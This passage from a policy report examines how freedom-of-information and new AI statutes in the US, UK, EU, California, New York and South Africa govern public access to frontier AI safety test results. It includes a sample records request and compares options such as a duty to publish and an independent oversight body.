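| Companies' business information | No public interest test | Public interest test, unless disclosure would be a breach of confidence | Public interest test |
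| Legal advice | No public interest test | Public interest test | Public interest test |
| Internal policy discussion | No public interest test | Public interest test | Public interest test, and the harm must be serious |

If the British government wrote a framework like the American one without involving the security services, it would have to explain why keeping the framework secret was more important than letting people know the rules. That would be difficult for the whole of a seven-page document, but could be easier for a list of thresholds that a hostile government might use.

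The exception in the first row could be very important for the institute. Section 23 of the act absolutely protects information that came from or relates to listed security bodies. One of them is GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, whose National Cyber Security Centre would be an obvious partner in testing hacking ability. If it helped with a test, the department might withhold everything about that test without considering the public interest. A requester can ask for records of tests in which no such body took part, or limit the request to the model's name, the date and the general subject.

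Commercial confidentiality should be a weaker reason to withhold the institute's own results. As with the housing department's accuracy report, the exemption for breach of confidence would normally cover only details that came from the developer, such as a description of an unreleased model. The developer could still claim that bad results would hurt its sales, and the department would have to weigh that against the public's interest in knowing about a dangerous product.

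Agreements with laboratories should be easier to obtain than test results. The government has published memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are non-binding, general plans for cooperation that give little detail on how a test works in practice. A requester can ask for any separate testing agreement, especially the terms on how long the institute gets access, whether the developer can comment on a report before publication, and who decides whether to publish. These terms affect how far people should trust the published results, and disclosing them would not reveal how to misuse a model.

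A request for all correspondence with a laboratory would probably exceed the cost limit. A request for the final report on one named model is a better first step.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, is part of the European Commission, so it is subject to Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. The regulation covers documents that an institution receives as well as those it writes. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the office reports on the risks of their most capable models. People in the EU can request those reports from the office, even though they have no right to demand them from the companies. Some newer laws elsewhere exclude safety reports from access law.

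The Commission may refuse to release a document because the AI Act requires the office to protect trade secrets and source code, and the regulation's exemption for commercial interests also applies. If it isn't clear whether to release a document, the Commission must normally consult the company. It could probably withhold detailed accounts of how testers got round a model's safeguards, but it would have a weaker case for withholding a description of the types of risk the developer had considered.

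Records of investigations will be harder to get. The regulation protects the purpose of inspections and investigations, and in some fields, including mergers and state aid, the EU's courts let the Commission presume that a whole investigation file is confidential without examining each document. The Commission may well claim the same presumption when the AI Office investigates a developer, and a requester would then have to show that a particular document falls outside it. A request is more likely to succeed if it seeks records that exist outside any investigation, such as the minutes of meetings with companies or the office's general testing methods.

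European law is more favourable to the disclosure of legal advice. In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled that the Council of the EU should, in principle, disclose its lawyers' advice on proposed legislation, because openness about legal doubts gives people more confidence in the result. The court allowed exceptions for advice that was especially sensitive or wide-ranging. The ruling concerned legislation, so it may not extend to advice on how the AI Office supervises one company. Even so, a requester seeking the legal basis of a European review framework would start from a much better position than Protect Democracy did.

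### A request about frontier model testing

The request below is for CAISI, through NIST. It leaves out the benchmarks, prompts and customer names that agencies are most likely to withhold, and lists the agreements first because they may determine access to everything else. A requester writing to the AI Security Institute would change the name of the law, ask for information held on the date of the request, and leave out the fee waiver.

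> Under the Freedom of Information Act, please send me: (1) each current agreement between CAISI and an AI developer about testing models before release, including amendments; (2) records sufficient to show, for each such test since 1 January 2026, the developer, the model, the dates of access and the general kinds of ability tested; (3) the final report of each test, or its summary and conclusions if you withhold the rest; (4) records sufficient to show whether CAISI recommended any delay, restriction or change before release, and what the developer did; and (5) the final version of the "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July 2026, with any annexes. I do not need test questions, attack methods, model weights or the names of developers' customers. If you withhold a record as classified, please tell me the level and date of classification. If another law requires secrecy,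 please identify the provision. I ask for a fee waiver because I will publish the records and an analysis of how the government tests these models. Please send item 1 without waiting for the others.

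## Changing the law so that it reaches frontier developers and their regulators

A frontier developer can usually refuse to show outsiders its test results, because most access laws bind only public bodies. Its regulator is a public body but can disclose only the information it holds. Where testing is voluntary, as in the United States, the developer largely decides what information the regulator holds. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, points out that the public can't judge the benchmarks in the White House framework, which hasn't been published.

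Some legislatures now require developers to report to a regulator, but they have often excluded those reports from access law, so the public may not learn what the reports contain.

### Exclusions in the new AI statutes

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office regular summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The act exempts both kinds of report, as well as reports from employee whistleblowers, from the state's public records law.

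The exemption has no public interest test and no end date. The legislature's reason is that the reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety". That justifies redacting the description of an unfixed flaw, but it is a poor reason to withhold the date of an incident or a report on a flaw the developer fixed two years ago.

The exemption covers the reports but does not mention the office's procedures or the number of reports it receives each month. A requester can ask for those, although California's general exemptions may still apply.

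New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's access law. It also exempts any report that the responsible office passes to another government body, so requesters can't use the access law to get a copy from the attorney general.

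A requester could argue that the exemption doesn't cover summaries of internal-use assessments. The exemption covers assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to submit the summaries is in section 1422. Section 1421, as set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, deals with documents that developers publish. A court could easily reject this argument, because developers make these assessments under the risk frameworks that section 1421 requires.

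In the European Union, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and public security "in accordance with Union or national law", but it doesn't exempt any particular document from disclosure. Article 55 applies the same duty to what developers submit about general-purpose models with systemic risk. Since the EU's access regulation is Union law, the Commission should still have to justify each refusal under one of that regulation's exceptions. This is an inference from the wording, but it gives requesters a better starting point than they have in California or New York.

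Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Someone who waits a year to ask for a developer's risk report may find that the regulator has deleted it.

The act's database has a closed section for police, migration and border systems, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires less information there than in the public section. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, entries about tests in real-world conditions also stay closed unless the provider agrees to make them public. Neither article prevents someone from asking a police force for its own records under national law.

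### A test report on cyberattacks

A hypothetical request helps to compare several ways legislators could change the law. Suppose a government institute tests whether a new model can help people carry out cyberattacks. With the model's help, testers complete 6 of 10 simulated attacks on company networks. The institute writes a 40-page report and sends the developer a copy. Four weeks later the developer releases the model, and a security researcher at a university asks for the report.

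The report gives the model version, the test dates, the results and the institute's advice to the developer. It also describes the developer's unpublished safeguards and lists the commands that worked, some of which exploit flaws that software companies haven't fixed. The results would help a hospital decide how urgently to improve its defences, but an attacker could use the commands against it.

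Today an American or British agency might well withhold all 40 pages on grounds of national security or commercial confidentiality.

### Requests to private companies

South Africa already lets people request records from companies. The *Promotion of Access to Information Act, 2000* (LawLibrary, 2000) requires a private body to hand over a record that someone needs to exercise or protect a right, unless a ground for refusal applies. The requester has to name the right and explain why the record is necessary. The company has 30 days to decide and can take up to 30 more for a large or complicated request. If it says a record doesn't exist, it must swear to this and describe its search in full.

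Under a law like this, access to a record depends on how it bears on people's rights rather than on who owns it. That suits frontier AI, because a company whose model can break into hospital networks may affect more people than most public bodies do.

South Africans have tested the law on large technology companies. Before the 2024 election, the Campaign for Free Expression asked Meta and other platforms what they were doing to protect the vote, and argued that people needed the information to vote safely (Press Council's *Investigation launched into Meta’s attempt to avoid South African law* (2024)). According to Techpoint Africa, the later complaints were about records such as the companies' risk assessments, which are much like the documents people want from AI developers. Meta replied that South African law did not apply to an American company. The country's Information Regulator rejected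 that argument, but *SA’s information watchdog takes on ‘Big Tech’* (Mawson, 2025) reports that Meta and Google were still refusing to comply in November 2025. The regulator had sought a legal opinion on its power over companies registered abroad. A developer would find it much harder to ignore a law like this if California passed it.

Even a domestic company can cause a long delay. In August 2023, a research centre at the University of the Witwatersrand asked the mining company Sibanye-Stillwater for annual reports on its commitments to workers and local communities. The company refused on commercial grounds 12 days later. In May 2026, 33 months after the request, the Information Regulator's *Sibanye Stillwater Enforcement Notice* (2026) ordered the company to release the reports because it had not produced enough evidence that disclosure would cause harm. A frontier model would be long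 out of date by then. The notice also criticises the centre for explaining its purpose poorly, so anyone using this right should describe exactly what they will do with the record.

Under such a law, the security researcher could ask the developer for its copy of the test report and cite freedom of scientific research, one of the rights the Witwatersrand centre relied on. The South African act doesn't let a company use commercial grounds to withhold test results that would reveal a serious public safety risk. A result of six successful attacks out of ten might reveal such a risk. But the act excludes preliminary tests done to develop a testing method from this rule, and a developer could claim that many AI evaluations are tests of that kind.

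The developer could withhold the commands, because the act allows refusals that protect the security of computer systems, but it would have to release whatever it could reasonably separate from them. A confidentiality agreement with the institute could be a bigger obstacle. The developer must refuse if disclosure would breach the agreement, unless the record reveals a substantial breach of the law or an imminent and serious danger, and the public interest clearly outweighs the harm. If the agreement permits disclosure, the researcher might get the results within 60 days, but it could take years if the developer contests the request.

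Companies would object that competitors will use the right of access to study them. They have some reason to worry, since businesses make the overwhelming majority of US federal requests, according to the Knight Institute essay. South African publishers have used their country's act to ask Google about its use of news and advertising practices, the Daily Maverick reports. Requiring requesters to name a right discourages some commercial requests, but not all. A legislature could reduce the problem further by covering only the largest developers, perhaps with California's revenue threshold, and only records about safety.

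### Records that suppliers keep

A more modest law would treat companies that supply AI to public bodies as holding the relevant records for the government, so access would no longer depend on finding a helpful clause in each contract. The argument for it is that people shouldn't lose access to records because the government paid someone else to do the work.

New York did something similar for private care providers. State law opens their records about the abuse and neglect of vulnerable people to the same extent as a state agency's (Justia's *2016 New York Laws*, 2016). Requests go to the Justice Center, a state body, which decides whether an exemption applies. Providers must then supply whatever it considers open to the public, and a requester can appeal a refusal and then go to court (Public.Law's *N.Y. Social Services Law Section 490*). A care home therefore doesn't need its own records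 office and doesn't decide for itself what to withhold.

It is harder to decide which of an AI company's records relate to its work for the government. A log of the housing department's prompts clearly does, but a safety test run before the department became a customer also concerns thousands of other customers. If one small contract exposed all such records, a large developer might stop selling to councils. New York avoided this problem by naming a subject, abuse and neglect. An AI law could similarly name test results, incidents and version histories for the product the public body uses.

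This change would do little for the researcher if the government had only tested the model. The institute's report is already a government record, and the same exemptions would apply to it. But if a department also used the model, the researcher could request the developer's own cyberattack tests of that version and its record of fixes. In Britain the answer would be due within 20 working days. The developer would probably argue that the tests concerned its general product and had nothing to do with the department.

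### A duty to publish

A duty to publish lets people read a document without first having to learn that it exists and request it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's law has almost the same rules.

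Governments can also impose the duty on themselves. The Knight Institute essay describes a 2020 Washington state law that bars agencies from using facial recognition until they have prepared an accountability report, invited public comment and held at least three community meetings.

The main weakness is that people get only what the legislature thought to list. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if it could cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It doesn't include help that the model gives to a human hacker, so the developer could leave the subject of the institute's test out of its public report. The developer also doesn't have to publish a report on a model that it never releases, even if staff use it every day, and California keeps the summaries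 about internal use secret.

A better law would refer specifically to the test report. It could require the institute to publish, on the day a model is released, the version tested, the test dates, the results, the institute's advice and whether the developer followed it. The researcher would then learn about the six successful attacks without making a request, and the commands would stay private.

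The law would also have to specify how to report the results. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of success each time it tries one of the attacks, and testers let it try ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

so the institute could truthfully report either a 20 per cent success rate or an 89 per cent one. Readers need the number of attempts to know which it means.

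### An independent body with confidential access

Some records are too dangerous to publish, but someone outside the developer and the testing institute should still check them. An independent body could read all 40 pages, decide whether the redactions were justified and publish its conclusions.

Aviation offers a good precedent. American accident investigators listen to cockpit recordings, which the law forbids them to release, but they publish the relevant parts of the transcript and their findings on the cause. The AI statutes provide a weaker precedent. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York's office must do the same from 2028. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed account of an incident would probably identify the company, so officials may publish little more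 than the number of incidents.

The Knight Institute essay criticises oversight that gives information to auditors or agencies that can't share it, because the public then has to take their word. It also describes a task force that New York City created in 2017 to recommend rules for automated decisions. The city wouldn't tell the task force which systems it used. An oversight body therefore needs the power to demand records, and to publish without permission from the government or the developer. The index by Adams and colleagues found independent oversight bodies for AI in only 28 of 135 countries.

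The body could get the institute's report as soon as it was finished. The researcher might read the body's findings a few weeks later, or up to a year later if the body published only annually. Collecting every developer's most dangerous test results in one place would also give spies an attractive target.

| Change | What the researcher would probably get | When | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to request companies' records | Results and test dates, from the developer's copy | 30 to 60 days, or years if the developer contests it | A foreign developer ignores the law |
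| Suppliers hold records for the government | The developer's own tests and fixes, if a public body uses the model | 20 working days in Britain, if nobody objects | Disputes over which records count |
| Duty to publish | Version, dates, results and advice | The day of release | The law omits something important |
| Independent body | Its conclusions about the full report | A few weeks to a year | The public can't check its judgement, and the records could leak |

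For this report, a duty to publish would work best, because the useful parts are predictable and lose value quickly. An independent body could then check what the institute had left out. A right to request companies' records would be more useful for documents that no legislator thought to list, such as the record of a developer's decision to release a model despite a bad result.

### Candour, evasion and attackers

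The best argument against extending access law is that companies may tell the government less if they expect the public to read it. A developer's engineer might mention a model's strange behaviour to the institute over the phone and never write it down. Where testing is voluntary, a developer embarrassed by the release of one report could refuse access to its next model, and the government might then miss a danger that no outsider could have found. South Africa's act addresses a similar problem inside government by letting public bodies withhold records if disclosure would inhibit frank advice.

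Compulsory reporting answers only part of this objection. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the rule covers. A developer can also comply with a report that reveals very little. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but "we found some improvement in cyber capabilities" could be accurate and still useless. Standard figures, including the number of attempts, make such vagueness harder.

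It also helps to protect early conversations more than final results. An engineer who reports a suspicion needs to know that a half-formed theory won't appear in a newspaper. There is much less reason to keep the institute's finished measurement secret. For anything in between, the law could end protection at a set point, such as when the developer fixes the flaw. South Africa protects policy advice for 20 years, which would be far too long for an AI model.

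Developers disclose some information even when they know it will become public. The California legislature found that publishing safety frameworks was already normal practice among the major developers before the law required it. But the developers chose what to include, so this is only modest evidence of how they would behave if others could demand their worst results.

Attackers could also use the disclosures. Even without the commands, criminals could use a score to choose which model to try. This matters less for a released model, since they can test it themselves and defenders can use the same score to prepare. For an unreleased model, a foreign intelligence service might see a very high score and decide that the weights were worth stealing. That is a good reason not to publish a score before release, but if the developer never releases the model, the independent body may be the only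 outsider that should see the result.

### Governments that have narrowed access

Some governments are moving in the opposite direction. In 2022 the UK Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, including work on making advanced AI safe, and left it outside the Freedom of Information Act. Ministers argued that a small agency should spend its time on research rather than paperwork. This argument is not very convincing, because the US Freedom of Information Act covers DARPA, the defence research agency that inspired ARIA. Requesters can still ask the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for its records about ARIA, but they won't get records that only ARIA holds.

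Ontario went further in 2026 by retroactively exempting ministers' records from its access law. A retroactive exemption can block a request for records that were open to the public when officials created them. If a minister had discussed a model's test results with its developer, someone who waited to request records of the discussion could lose the chance to get them. A duty to publish protects better against this, because even if a later government repeals the duty, it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.
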